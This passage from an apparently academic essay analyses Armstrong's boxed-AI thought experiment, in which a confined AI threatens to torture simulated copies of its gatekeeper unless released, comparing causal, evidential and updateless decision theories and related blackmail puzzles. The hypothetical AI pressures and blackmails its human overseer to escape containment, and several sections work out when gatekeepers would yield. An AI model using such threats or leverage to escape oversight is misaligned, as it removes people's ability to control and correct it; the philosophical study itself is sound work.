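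The real gatekeeper releases the AI four times in five if he is a thirder and less than once in a million times if he is a halfer. A halfer has to be almost certain that the original refused before he reaches odds of a million to one that he is a copy. In the running-copies version, where Dave believes the AI and knows that the copies exist, the dispute between halfers and thirders doesn't affect what he should do.

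People may end up randomising even without a coin. Neal considers a variant of Newcomb's problem that has the same instability, in which the participant must also bet on whether the Predictor was right. He imagines a display that shows the participant's current choice and a button that switches it. The participant knows roughly but not exactly when the display will freeze. Each time the other choice looks better, he presses the button, which changes what he expects to do and soon makes the first choice look better again. Neal concludes that the share of time the display spends on each choice settles near the balance point, so the final choice is effectively random. A Dave who kept changing his mind until a hidden deadline would also choose more or less at random.

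This solution works only if the original and the copies randomise independently. Armstrong's AI promises to replay Dave's experiences perfectly, and the replay might include the result of his coin toss. Every copy would then get the same result as the original, and copies exist only if that result was "refuse". A gatekeeper whose coin came up "release" could infer that he was the original, and would want to refuse. One whose coin came up "refuse" would probably be a copy, and would want to release the AI. Dave would then have no ratifiable policy.

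### Why the same belief helps in Newcomb's problem

The belief that one may be a simulation is viewed more favorably in the literature on Newcomb's problem, where it can lead a causal decision theorist to take one box and collect the million. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) gives an earlier version of Neal's argument. A participant could base his choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters, so only a Predictor with a copy of him could reliably predict it. If the participant may be that copy, his choice can affect the prediction "in an ordinary, causal way".

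To find out how far the argument extends, Cooper and colleagues asked whether suitable self-locating beliefs can always lead a follower of CDT to the *ex ante* optimal policy. A policy is a probability for each act, and the *ex ante* optimal one is the best policy judged from the start, before the agent is in the situation. In Newcomb's problem it is to take one box. They consider worlds where other things depend on the agent's policy, such as predictions or the choices of a similar person.

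The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had already shown in 1997 that this works when the other decision-makers are exact copies. If the agent is a thirder, the *ex ante* optimal policy is always ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to less exact relationships. In one of their examples, the Predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate the participant. If he doesn't, he fills the opaque box at random, so he is right only 75 per cent of the time overall. *Ex ante*, the expected value of taking one box is $750,000 and that of taking both is $251,000. A thirder has credence 1/3 in being the simulation, so the expected causal gain from taking one box is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667, and CDT also recommends taking one box.

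Where the relationship is more complicated, Cooper and colleagues treat the other person or the Predictor as if he ran several simulations of the agent and acted on the results. This method requires that the others' behaviour vary smoothly with the agent's policy and that everyone randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues prove that the first condition is necessary in general, because when behaviour jumps suddenly, there are problems in which no reasonable rule for self-locating belief makes the *ex ante* optimal policy ratifiable. They count a rule as reasonable, roughly, if it gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist and none to situations that cannot arise.

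Their theorem also allows bad policies to be ratifiable. In another of their examples, twin sisters who have robbed a bank must each decide whether to testify against the other, and one sister decides twice, with no memory of the first time. The other sister's best policy, keeping quiet about 88 per cent of the time, is ratifiable. So are always testifying and her worst possible policy, keeping quiet about 36 per cent of the time. CDT needs some further rule for choosing among these policies.

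The theorem does cover an impartial gatekeeper. Cooper and colleagues attach value to how the whole story ends, so every copy of the agent wants the same outcome, and this is also true of impartial gatekeepers. The copies-after-refusal version provides a check. If everyone refuses with probability x, the real gatekeeper releases the AI with probability 1 − x. Otherwise the AI makes N copies, and each copy refuses with probability x. The expected badness, judged from the start, is

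(1 − x)R + x²NT,

which is lowest at x = R/(2NT) = 0.1. A thirder using CDT arrives at the same figure. If he is the original, refusing causes xNT of torture on average, and if he is a copy, refusing causes his own. His costs balance when 2xNT = R, which again gives 0.1. An impartial halfer would balance at about 0.2, where the expected badness is 1,000,000 instead of the thirder's 950,000. Piccione and Rubinstein's result therefore needs thirding.

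The theorem doesn't cover a personal gatekeeper, because if he is a copy, he wants to avoid his own torture and no other copy cares whether he does. In both Newcomb's problem and Dave's, the agent gives great weight to the possibility that he is a simulation, and CDT tells him to do whatever pays in that case. The Predictor's simulation rewards the policy that the real participant would have wanted, whereas the AI has set up its simulations to reward the opposite policy.

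One of Armstrong's commenters suggested that Dave change the incentives by committing himself to building a friendly superintelligence later and having it run simulations of this same conversation, in which copies that refuse receive "a blissful posthuman existence". If Dave is sure that there will be M such copies, and the reward is as good as the torture is bad, then the expected badness of refusing is proportional to N − M, and that of releasing the AI is proportional to R. On the standard numbers, he should refuse once M exceeds four million. The AI could respond by claiming to run more copies of its own, and a follower of CDT would have to change his answer again.

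## What evidential decision theory recommends

EDT gives Dave different advice depending on whose suffering he counts. In the running-copies version, a gatekeeper who counts only his own suffering should refuse to release the AI, however many copies it runs, while an impartial one should release it. Both recommendations rest on the premise that exact copies in identical situations choose alike, so Dave's answer is evidence of what the real gatekeeper and every copy will answer.

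### The formula

*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) credits the standard form of EDT to Richard Jeffrey. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write it so that it differs from CDT in a single term. The value of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(K and A),

where K covers everything the agent's act does not cause, and P(K | A) is the probability of K given that he does A. CDT uses P(K) instead. In Dave's case, K includes whether he is a copy and what everyone else answers. CDT holds the probabilities of these things fixed when it compares his options, while EDT lets them change with his answer.

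Isaacs and Levinstein explain that EDT is appealing because someone who wants to know how well he would do by performing an act needs to consider only the worlds in which he performs it, and P(K | A) is the probability of K in those worlds.

The formula works only if Dave has some doubt about what he will do. If he were certain that he would refuse, any probability conditional on his releasing the AI would be undefined. *Functional Decision Theory* points out that EDT can recommend any act to an agent who is certain of performing it.

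### When the copies choose alike

Suppose Dave believes the AI in the running-copies version. If he refuses, he should infer that everyone else in his position refuses too. The real AI then stays confined, and a personal gatekeeper expects to lose only qT, the probability that he is a copy multiplied by the badness of his torture. If he says yes, he should infer that the original says yes. He cares about the real world whether he is the original or a copy, so in both cases he expects to lose all of R.

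| | Badness of refusing | Badness of releasing | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal gatekeeper | qT = 0.9999998 | R = 1,000,000 | Refuse | Release |
| Impartial gatekeeper | NT = 5,000,000 | R = 1,000,000 | Release | Release |

Under CDT, the personal gatekeeper's expected loss from releasing the AI was only 0.2, because R was multiplied by his tiny chance of being the original, but under EDT he has to count R in full. Adding copies can't raise his expected loss from refusing above the loss from one copy's torture, because q stays below 1 however large N is. He would therefore release the AI only if he minded his own torture more than its escape.

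One commenter asked whether Dave would undergo torture to save the world. That question misdescribes his choice under CDT, but under EDT it describes the personal gatekeeper's choice exactly. If he refuses, he can expect to be tortured and the AI to stay confined, whereas if he agrees, he can expect to avoid torture and the AI to go free.

The gatekeeper also does better by his own standards if he and all his copies follow EDT, because the AI then stays in its box, whereas the original lets it out if they all follow CDT.

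The impartial gatekeeper must count every copy that refuses along with him, so he weighs five million tortures against releasing the AI. The commenter thought this gatekeeper should also refuse, arguing that even if the torture of a trillion copies outweighed the death of humanity, those copies would have chosen to undergo it, and "they also get a vote".

Consent can change what EDT recommends only by changing T. If choosing the torture made it less than a fifth as bad, the loss from refusing would be less than 1,000,000 and the impartial gatekeeper should refuse. Otherwise, impartial copies doing this calculation would all vote for release, contrary to the commenter's position.

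EDT also gives settled advice in the copies-after-refusal version, where CDT gave none. It judges each answer using the beliefs Dave would have if he gave it. If he says yes, he must be the original, and he loses R. If he refuses, he is almost certainly a copy, and the loss is about 1 for a personal gatekeeper and 5,000,000 for an impartial one. EDT therefore recommends the same answers as in the running-copies version. In the hostage version, Dave knows who he is and nobody else is choosing, so EDT agrees with CDT.

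### When the copies might answer differently

Armstrong's AI promises a perfect replay, but Neal thinks that even a very good simulation of a person could sometimes decide differently. A slight error in reproducing his memories or the timing of his reactions might tip the decision.

Let d be the amount by which Dave's yes, compared with his no, raises the probability that any other given person in his position says yes. For exact copies, d is 1. For people whose answers are unrelated, it is 0. In the running-copies version, the formula tells a personal gatekeeper to refuse when

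d > T/R − 1/N.

With the standard numbers, the right-hand side is 0.0000008, so he should refuse if his answer shifts the others' chances by more than about one in 1.25 million. Adding copies raises this threshold, but never above T/R, which is one in a million.

For an impartial gatekeeper, releasing the AI is better than refusing by

(NT − R) × (1 + dN)/(N + 1).

This is positive whenever NT is greater than R, whatever the value of d. A weaker correlation makes his choice matter less but doesn't change it, because it reduces the tortures and the release that he associates with his answer in the same proportion.

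| Shift in the others' chances (d) | Personal gatekeeper | Impartial gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse, by 999,999 | Release, by 4,000,000 |
| 0.01 | Refuse, by 9,999 | Release, by 40,001 |
| 0.0000008 | Neither | Release, by 4 |
| 0 | Release, by 0.8 | Release, by 0.8 |

The bottom row reproduces CDT's figures, so even a very slight correlation is enough to make EDT disagree with CDT about the personal gatekeeper. Neal finds a similar threshold for two embezzlers, Alice and Sue. Each must decide whether to leave a $1 million payment to the other in place or replace it with $1,000 for herself. EDT recommends leaving the payment if doing so raises the probability that the other woman leaves hers by more than one in a thousand.

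Neal's analysis of a Newcomb participant who may be the Predictor's simulation shows the same effect. If the simulation wants the real participant to get the money, CDT favours taking one box by $499,500 however accurate the Predictor is. EDT favours it by $999,000 multiplied by the Predictor's accuracy. The figures are equal at 50 per cent accuracy, where the participant's choice tells him nothing about his counterpart's. Above that, EDT's figure is larger because it also counts the good news about the counterpart's choice.

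If the simulation doesn't care about the real participant, CDT again recommends taking two boxes, but EDT still recommends taking one. So concern for the real world makes the theories agree in Neal's problem but disagree in Dave's, where a copy's answer is only evidence about the real AI. Neal concludes that the simulated version of Newcomb's problem can't help decide which theory is correct.

#### Could Dave's self-knowledge remove the correlation?

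Some defenders of EDT argue that correlations of this kind often disappear once the agent considers her own desires and beliefs. Their usual example is Susan, who enjoys smoking and believes that smoking is harmless but that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. EDT seems to recommend that she not smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. According to the "tickle defence", the lesion works by giving her a desire to smoke, so once she notices the desire, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion.

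Dave could try the same move. If he notices an inclination to refuse, he might already know what his copies are inclined to do, and d would fall to 0. A personal gatekeeper would then release the AI. But Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, has a reply, which Neal quotes in discussing the embezzlers. If two people share a chancy process of deliberation, each has to finish deliberating to learn where it leads, even if they already know their own inclinations. Until then, either person's decision is evidence about the other's. Ahmed's reply applies well to Dave and his copies.

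A gatekeeper's expectations about himself can also distort the correlation between his choice and his copies' choices. *Functional Decision Theory* describes an agent who can take $1 or $100. She believes that she would take the $100 only if a cosmic ray had disrupted her brain, in which case she would need a $1,000 hospital check-up. EDT recommends taking the $1, so her belief is never corrected. Similarly, a gatekeeper might be so sure of refusing that he thinks he would say yes only through a slip that his copies did not share. A yes would then be almost no evidence about what they choose, and EDT would favour it. But if he said yes for this reason, it would not be a slip, and his copies would presumably have reached the same answer by the same reasoning.

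Copies that reason alike can also make different choices if they deliberately randomise. Neal imagines a Predictor who runs three simulations and predicts whatever most of them choose. Participants do best if each takes one box with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns the real one eight cents more on average than if all of them always took one box. Neal's point is that a real person and his simulations can be different people whose choices differ. In the running-copies version, randomising doesn't help either gatekeeper, because his expected loss is linear in his probability of refusing and so is lowest when he either always refuses or never does.

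### When no answer can save a simulated person

The commenter who proposed the torture-regardless version calls the person outside every simulation Omega, and argues that if you say no, Omega must have said no too, since you are either Omega or a simulated person who exists only because Omega refused. Simulated people then outnumber Omega by millions to one, so by refusing you learn that you are almost certainly a simulated person who will be tortured. Saying yes leaves open the possibility that Omega also said yes, in which case the AI made no simulated people and you are Omega.

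This threat doesn't move a personal gatekeeper on the standard numbers, because he still minds the AI's release a million times more than his own torture. It does work on a purely selfish gatekeeper who loses only 0.5 if he is the original and releases the AI. (Neal doubts that such selfishness is coherent. Who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" would seem to have no reason to care about his future self.)

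The first case assumes that the simulated people are exact copies. If the selfish gatekeeper refuses, the original refused too, so he faces almost certain torture, with an expected loss of 0.9999998. If he releases the AI, he is the original and loses 0.5. EDT therefore recommends releasing it. CDT recommends refusing, because refusing dominates for him as it does for a personal gatekeeper.

The commenter didn't assume exact copies, however. Half of the argument still holds without them, because a simulated person exists only if Omega refused. The other half becomes weaker, because a simulated person might say yes even though Omega said no.

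Whether saying yes is still good news can then depend on how Dave forms self-locating beliefs. Suppose he thinks the real gatekeeper is equally likely to say yes or no, and expects half of any simulated people to say yes.

- A thirder has about four chances in ten million of being the original, whichever answer he gives. His answer tells him nothing, so he should refuse, in case he is the original.
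- A Lewisian halfer who says yes has a one-in-three chance of being simulated, and expects to lose 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.5, or about 0.67. If he refuses, he expects to lose about 1, so he should release the AI.

The commenter also applied the argument to rewards. Suppose someone has a computer that can simulate a huge number of people, each facing the same decision about whether to switch on such a computer. If he switches it on, he should conclude that he is almost certainly one of the simulated people. If he has programmed it to give each of them a lottery win or a 10,000-year afterlife, switching it on would be excellent news by EDT's standards. But the real person who built the machine would get nothing from it.

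### Paying for good news

David Lewis complained in 1981 that followers of EDT irrationally choose acts for the good news they bring rather than for what they cause, and that the theory "commends the ostrich as rational". The selfish gatekeeper looks like an example. If he and everyone like him say yes, there are no copies and he is the original. He gives up 0.5 to avoid torture that the AI was never going to inflict on him, and gains only the news that he is the original.

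Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use blackmail to make a similar objection. In their problem, an AI that trades stocks believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher known for honesty sends it a message. *Functional Decision Theory* retells the problem with termites, under the name XOR blackmail ("xor" means that exactly one of two things is true). A householder hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter only if exactly one of these statements holds:

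1. The house has no termites, and she will pay the predictor $1,000 when she reads the letter.
2. The house has termites, and she will not pay.

An evidential decision theorist who has received the letter reasons that if she pays, the house is sound, and if she doesn't, it is infested, so she pays. A causal decision theorist doesn't pay, because paying can't remove termites. The tickle defence doesn't help here, since even someone who knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly should pay according to EDT.

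Suppose one house in a hundred has termites. Someone disposed to pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, so her average loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. Someone disposed to refuse gets it only when her house is infested, and her average loss is $10,000. Both have termites equally often. Yudkowsky, in *termite dilemma*, objects to calling this blackmail, and in his version of the letter the predictor states that it didn't put the termites there. The AI, by contrast, would create the suffering it threatens. Even so, the selfish gatekeeper and the householder who pays make the same mistake, if it is one, because they give in only when they are not in danger.

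The personal gatekeeper's refusal in the running-copies version is harder to dismiss in this way. *Functional Decision Theory* compares a predictor and the person it predicts to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, the other will too, because both are doing the same sum. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) also uses this relation, called subjunctive dependence, and argues that a theory based on it escapes the counterexamples to both EDT and CDT. The original's answer depends in this sense on the reasoning a copy is carrying out, whereas the presence of termites in a house does not depend on its owner's reasoning. A copy who refuses still accepts torture without causing any benefit, but the news he gets is about a decision he shares with the original.

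#### Diluting bad news

Isaacs and Levinstein think that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's complaint, but they offer a cleaner case without a predictor. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, they show him a light, red for tails and green for heads, that matches the coin 90 per cent of the time. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red. The captors then erase his memory of the round. John is certain that he makes the same choice whenever he sees red.

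Paying cannot change how the coin landed, but if John is someone who pays, he sees red more often, so a red light is weaker evidence of tails. Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin that makes one light bright and the other dim, so that no two of John's experiences are alike and all the major views about self-locating belief agree. After seeing a red light, he is 90 per cent confident of torture if he doesn't pay and about 87 per cent confident if he does. EDT therefore recommends paying, although people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't.

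Dave can dilute bad news in the same way in the copies-after-refusal version, if he and the copies can each decide by a private random draw. Suppose Dave is an impartial thirder, and let x be his chance of refusing, as before. If x is 0, he must be the original, and his expected badness is 1,000,000. If x is 0.0002, the original refuses only one time in 5,000, but the AI then creates five million people, so Dave should be 99.9 per cent confident that he is in a world where the original refused. About 1,000 copies in that world also refuse and are tortured. Given that he is hearing the threat, his expected badness is about 2,000.

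The prospect looks 500 times better, yet the AI still gets out 4,999 times in 5,000. Judged from the start, the expected badness is 999,800, hardly an improvement. Other values of x would do better by that measure, and a halfer who follows EDT chooses the best one, refusing one time in ten. So this fault comes from combining EDT with thirding. Isaacs and Levinstein find something similar in John's original case, which has no second coin and where EDT does not recommend paying if he forms his beliefs as double halfers do.

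#### The evidentialist's replies

Ahmed replies to the ostrich charge by distinguishing several senses of it. Isaacs and Levinstein report that he reserves the term for a theory that would recommend changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fantastic. EDT does not recommend the pill, because taking it is not evidence that things are going well. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill but still think John is foolish to pay.

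An evidentialist can also defend the householder's decision to pay by comparing outcomes among people who have received the letter. Those who pay lose $1,000, and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. She has received the letter, so this seems to be the comparison that matters to her. The selfish gatekeeper can make the same argument about exact copies in the torture-regardless version, since nobody who says yes is tortured and nearly everybody who refuses is.

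Causalists usually answer, as Isaacs and Levinstein describe for Newcomb's problem, that this compares the wrong groups. People who pay start out in better situations, and among people whose houses are in the same condition, those who keep their money always do better. Neither side can persuade the other this way, because they disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when he compares himself with other people. In John's case, the evidentialist doesn't have this defence, because the people who pay are no better off as a group than those who don't.

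## What updateless reasoning recommends

Updateless reasoning's advice to Dave depends on how the AI chooses whom to threaten and how he values the copies' suffering. On the standard numbers, an impartial gatekeeper should refuse if the AI is less than a fifth as likely to threaten a gatekeeper it knows will refuse as one it knows will yield. If it is equally likely to threaten both, he should release it. A personal gatekeeper should refuse in almost any circumstances, unless he counts every future copy's torture as fully his own.

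### Choosing before looking

Updateless reasoning is easiest to see in a bet that looks bad only once you know how it turned out. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the rationality forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2009) imagines a perfectly honest predictor that tosses a fair coin. The coin lands tails, so the predictor asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 after tails. You will never meet the predictor again. Nesov also supposes that the coin lands the same way in nearly all parallel worlds, so you can't console yourself that copies of you elsewhere won the $10,000.

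Paying now gains you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with zero for refusing, so updateless reasoning recommends paying. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing once the predictor has asked, although a follower of either theory would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand to pay.

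The figure of $4,950 assumes that no other kind of predictor exists. One commenter proposed an opposite kind that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay the first. If a share s of predictors are of the opposite kind, paying is worth (1 − s) × $4,950 and refusing is worth s × $10,000, so refusing is the better policy once s exceeds about 33 per cent. An updateless reasoner therefore has to estimate how likely he was to meet each kind of predictor, even after he has met one.

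In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) turned this way of thinking into a general procedure. He describes an AI that knows its own source code, S, and receives an input, X, containing all its memories and sensory data. The AI treats the universe as a program that runs S in certain places. It finds every place where the program runs S on X, works out how the whole program would unfold for each possible output, and gives the output whose result it prefers. If it is unsure which program the universe is, it weighs the candidates by probability.

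This AI never revises its probabilities in light of X, but it can still learn from experience. In one of Dai's examples, an AI watches someone draw balls from an urn holding five red and five white, and must give the probability that each ball will be red. The best rule for predicting from past draws is to give the share of red balls among those left, as ordinary updating also recommends. The two approaches give different recommendations in cases like Nesov's, where someone else's behaviour depends on the rule itself.

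A later version chooses all the responses at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets it out formally. A policy π specifies an output for every possible input, and its expected utility is

EU(π) = Σ M(π, E) × U(E),

where M(π, E) is the agent's probability that events would take the course E if he followed π, and U(E) is the value of that course. The agent finds the policy with the highest total, which he can do before receiving any input, and then looks up what it says about the input he gets.

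Dave's decision procedure takes the AI's threat as input and runs once in the original Dave, once in each copy, and perhaps once more if the AI simulates him to predict his answer. If the copying is exact, every run gives the same output, so Dave can choose that output without asking which run he is. The number of copies affects how much harm a policy does, but Dave doesn't need to assign a probability to being a copy, so the dispute between halfers and thirders doesn't arise.

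### How functional decision theory is related

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. A follower of FDT treats his decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. He imagines a change in everything that depends on that output, including the choices of his copies and the forecasts of anyone who has modelled him accurately, whereas a follower of CDT imagines a change only in his own act and its effects.

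*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* divides Dai's theory into two ideas. The first is policy selection, which means choosing a rule for responding to observations instead of choosing an act after making them. The second is to imagine that the algorithm gives a different output everywhere it runs. FDT adopts the second idea directly. In its simplest form, the agent chooses one act at a time, but it doesn't treat its observations as fixed, as Fiona's response to the blackmail letter showed.

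Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a form of FDT that chooses whole policies to one that chooses single actions, but they say the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. Dave and his copies all hear the same message, so both forms recommend the same choice.

### Two blackmail problems

In the *mechanical blackmail* problem, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. Because publication would hurt her too, she runs it only if she predicts the victim will pay. The victim receives a letter saying that the program is running.

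CDT and EDT both recommend paying, since the choice is now between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. Yet before the blackmailer made her prediction, a follower of either theory would have paid for the chance to commit to refusing. FDT recommends refusing. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, people who would pay always receive a letter and lose $1,000, while people who would refuse never receive one.

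The advice changes if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Suppose that 0.09 per cent of the time she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. A policy of refusing then costs $900 on average, and the victim should still refuse, even when she is holding the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. If the error rate is 0.11 per cent, refusing costs $1,100 on average, and the victim should pay.

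*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a problem called *counterfactual blackmail*. A researcher has the source code of an AI that trades stocks and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He also has a virus that would crash the market a day after he deployed it, costing him and the AI at least $150 million each, unless the AI paid $100 million. He deploys the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. CDT recommends paying once the virus is out. Updateless reasoning recommends refusing, because the researcher would never have deployed the virus against an AI that refuses.

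Another variant, *retro blackmail*, shows why policy selection isn't enough. The researcher has only the AI's original code, and the AI can modify itself before he decides whether to deploy the virus. An agent that selects policies but considers only their causal effects sees no point in modifying itself to refuse, because nothing it does now can affect a forecast based on its old code. Depending on how it models the situation, it might even pay $49 million to avoid the modification.

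Dave is in a similar position if the AI studied him before he had thought about how to answer threats. If he considers only what his policy causes, he will conclude that a policy of refusing does not deter the AI, because it was equally likely to threaten him whatever he decided. The case for refusing requires him to treat the AI's forecast as depending on the reasoning he is doing now.

### When refusing deters the AI

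Let f be the chance that the AI makes its threat to a known refuser, and g the chance that it makes the threat to a known yielder. Since the AI is truthful, it carries out any threat it makes. An impartial gatekeeper with a policy of refusing then has an expected badness of f × NT, and one with a policy of yielding has an expected badness of g × R. He should refuse when

fNT < gR, or f/g < R/(NT) = 0.2.

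Dave only needs to know how many times less likely this conversation would have been if the AI had known he would refuse, not how likely he was to end up in it. The same formula covers both blackmail problems.

| Threat | Cost of yielding | Cost of refusing | Refuse if f/g is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 0.67 |
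| Boxed AI, impartial gatekeeper | 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 0.2 |

The condition is the same in the hostage and running-copies versions. Under both CDT and EDT, an impartial gatekeeper who believes the threat in the hostage version should release the AI, so an updateless gatekeeper who refuses departs from both theories.

#### How accurate the AI must be

Suppose the AI threatens only gatekeepers it predicts will yield, and its predictions are right with probability a, whichever kind of gatekeeper it faces. Then g = a and f = 1 − a, and refusing is the better policy when

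a > NT/(NT + R).

On the standard numbers, updateless reasoning recommends refusing if the AI's accuracy in predicting the gatekeeper's response is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. At 99 per cent accuracy, the expected loss is 50,000 for a policy of refusing and 990,000 for a policy of yielding. The accuracy needed to favour refusing rises with the number of copies the AI threatens to torture.

| Copies (N) | Refuse if f/g is below | Accuracy needed |
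|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 5 million | 0.2 | 83% |
| 5 billion | 0.0002 | 99.98% |
| 1 trillion | 0.000001 | 99.9999% |

An AI that can make perfect copies of Dave, as it claims, should be able to predict him well enough to meet even the higher standards, because it can put a copy through the conversation and see what he says. A gatekeeper who doubts that the AI can predict him should therefore also doubt that it can copy him.

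Refusing only some of the time doesn't help if the AI's chance of making the threat falls steadily as Dave's chance of refusing rises. In that case, either always refusing or never refusing has the lowest expected badness.

#### Whether the AI would be selective

An AI that predicts accurately might still threaten people it knows will refuse. The blackmailers in the two standard problems have a strong reason not to, because carrying out the threat would harm them as much as their victims. Armstrong's AI has much less to lose. Dave is about to leave, the threat takes a few sentences, and if he refuses, the AI stays in the box. Because it is truthful, it would then have to spend computing power on torture, and an alarmed gatekeeper might switch it off. These drawbacks could make it selective about whom it threatens, but nothing in the story guarantees that they would.

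If the AI threatens everyone alike, f/g is 1 and a policy of refusing deters no threats. Refusing is then five times as bad as yielding, so the impartial gatekeeper should release the AI. Suppose instead that some of the AIs he might have met predict perfectly and threaten only gatekeepers who would yield, while the rest threaten everyone. He should then refuse only if more than 80 per cent are of the first kind. An AI might also prefer to threaten refusers, like the opposite predictor in Nesov's problem. That would make f greater than g and strengthen the case for release.

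In the copies-after-refusal version, if the AI threatens everyone and Dave and his copies can randomise independently, the best policy is again to refuse one time in ten. An impartial thirder using CDT reaches the same figure, as does a halfer using EDT. Armstrong observes that these two combinations generally lead to the same decisions, so an agent's decision theory and her rule for self-locating belief can't be inferred from her choices alone. An updateless gatekeeper reaches the figure without using the thirder or halfer rule. If the AI replays Dave's coin toss along with everything else, the copies always repeat his refusal, so he should release the AI.

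### Whose torture counts before the copying?

When a personal gatekeeper thinks of "my torture" during the conversation, "my" refers to whoever is thinking the thought, which is all that CDT and EDT require. But an updateless reasoner judges policies as if the copying had not yet happened, when it isn't clear which of the future people he should count as himself. Dai's AI ranks possible histories of the universe, and a history doesn't mark one of its inhabitants as "me". Dai lists translating people's preferences faithfully into this form as an open problem.

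Armstrong tackles the same difficulty in the Sleeping Beauty problem with anthropic decision theory, a version of updateless and functional decision theory for puzzles about self-location. It uses only things that halfers and thirders agree on, such as the fairness of the coin, Beauty's preferences and the fact that her copies are identical. One of its principles is that an agent can commit to a future decision unless her future self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. A personal gatekeeper is a borderline case for this principle, because his copies will remember any resolution he made before the conversation, but each will be worried about a different person's torture.

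Armstrong's altruistic Beauties either add up or average everyone's wellbeing. Selfishness also comes in two versions, a "psychological approach" and a "physically selfish" one, which lead to different decisions. For Dave, "my torture" can be read in at least three ways.

| Whose torture he counts in advance | Badness of refusing, once threatened | Badness of releasing | Refuse if f/g is below |
|---|---|---|---|
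| Only the original's | 0 | 1,000,000 | Any value |
| That of one person, equally likely to be the original or any copy | 0.9999998 | 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| That of everyone who will remember being him | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2 |

On the first reading, Dave identifies with his body, which the AI can't torture because it stays outside the computer, so he refuses whatever the AI does. On the second, he expects to become one of N + 1 people and doesn't know which. He refuses unless the AI is about a million times as likely to threaten people who refuse as people who yield. An altruist who averaged the copies' suffering instead of adding it up would do the same.

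The third reading treats each copy as fully the gatekeeper himself. This removes the only difference between the personal and impartial gatekeepers, so they face the same calculation. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) says "You're all your copies at once", but this doesn't support the third reading, because the post is about how to act when you can't tell which copy you are. It implies that Dave's answer settles what all the copies do, but not how he should weigh their pain. On the readings that preserve this difference, a personal gatekeeper refuses even if the AI threatens everyone alike, so in the running-copies version he sides with EDT against CDT.

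### The threat has already been made

The main objection to updateless reasoning is that it recommends acting on considerations that no longer apply. Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that includes parts of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. A blackmailer knows a secret that would ruin you and wants $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that this will never happen again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Functional decision theory can advise you not to, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

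An impartial gatekeeper could say the same. A policy of refusing may have made the threat unlikely, but it has failed in his case, and sticking to it now makes the outcome worse by 4,000,000.

Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of FDT do better, because the result depends on which gatekeepers are compared. Suppose the AI is 99 per cent accurate and selective. Among gatekeepers it has threatened, those who yield do better by 4,000,000. Among all gatekeepers, including those it leaves alone, those who refuse do better by 940,000 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the second comparison, as long as the problem is "fair", meaning that the outcome depends on what the agent does in that problem and not on which theory he uses to decide. Schwarz answers that a causal decision theorist would consider even Newcomb's problem unfair, since the outcome depends partly on a box whose contents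 the participant can't control. He concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

#### Replies from defenders

One defender, commenting under Schwarz's post in 2022, pointed out that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If the secret is worth $100,000, you should refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer is less than one hundred-thousandth as likely to target refusers as payers. Schwarz accepted this, but said that some blackmailers could be reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and he still thinks you should pay them. The defender's point makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out. It applies less well to Dave, whose threshold for refusing is 0.2, which is easy to meet if the AI is selective.

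Yudkowsky and Soares's best case against Schwarz's reasoning is a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and offers to take him to the city if he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether he is lying. Once he is in the city, she can no longer leave him in the desert, so CDT and EDT both advise him not to pay. If he knows he will follow that advice, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave him to die.

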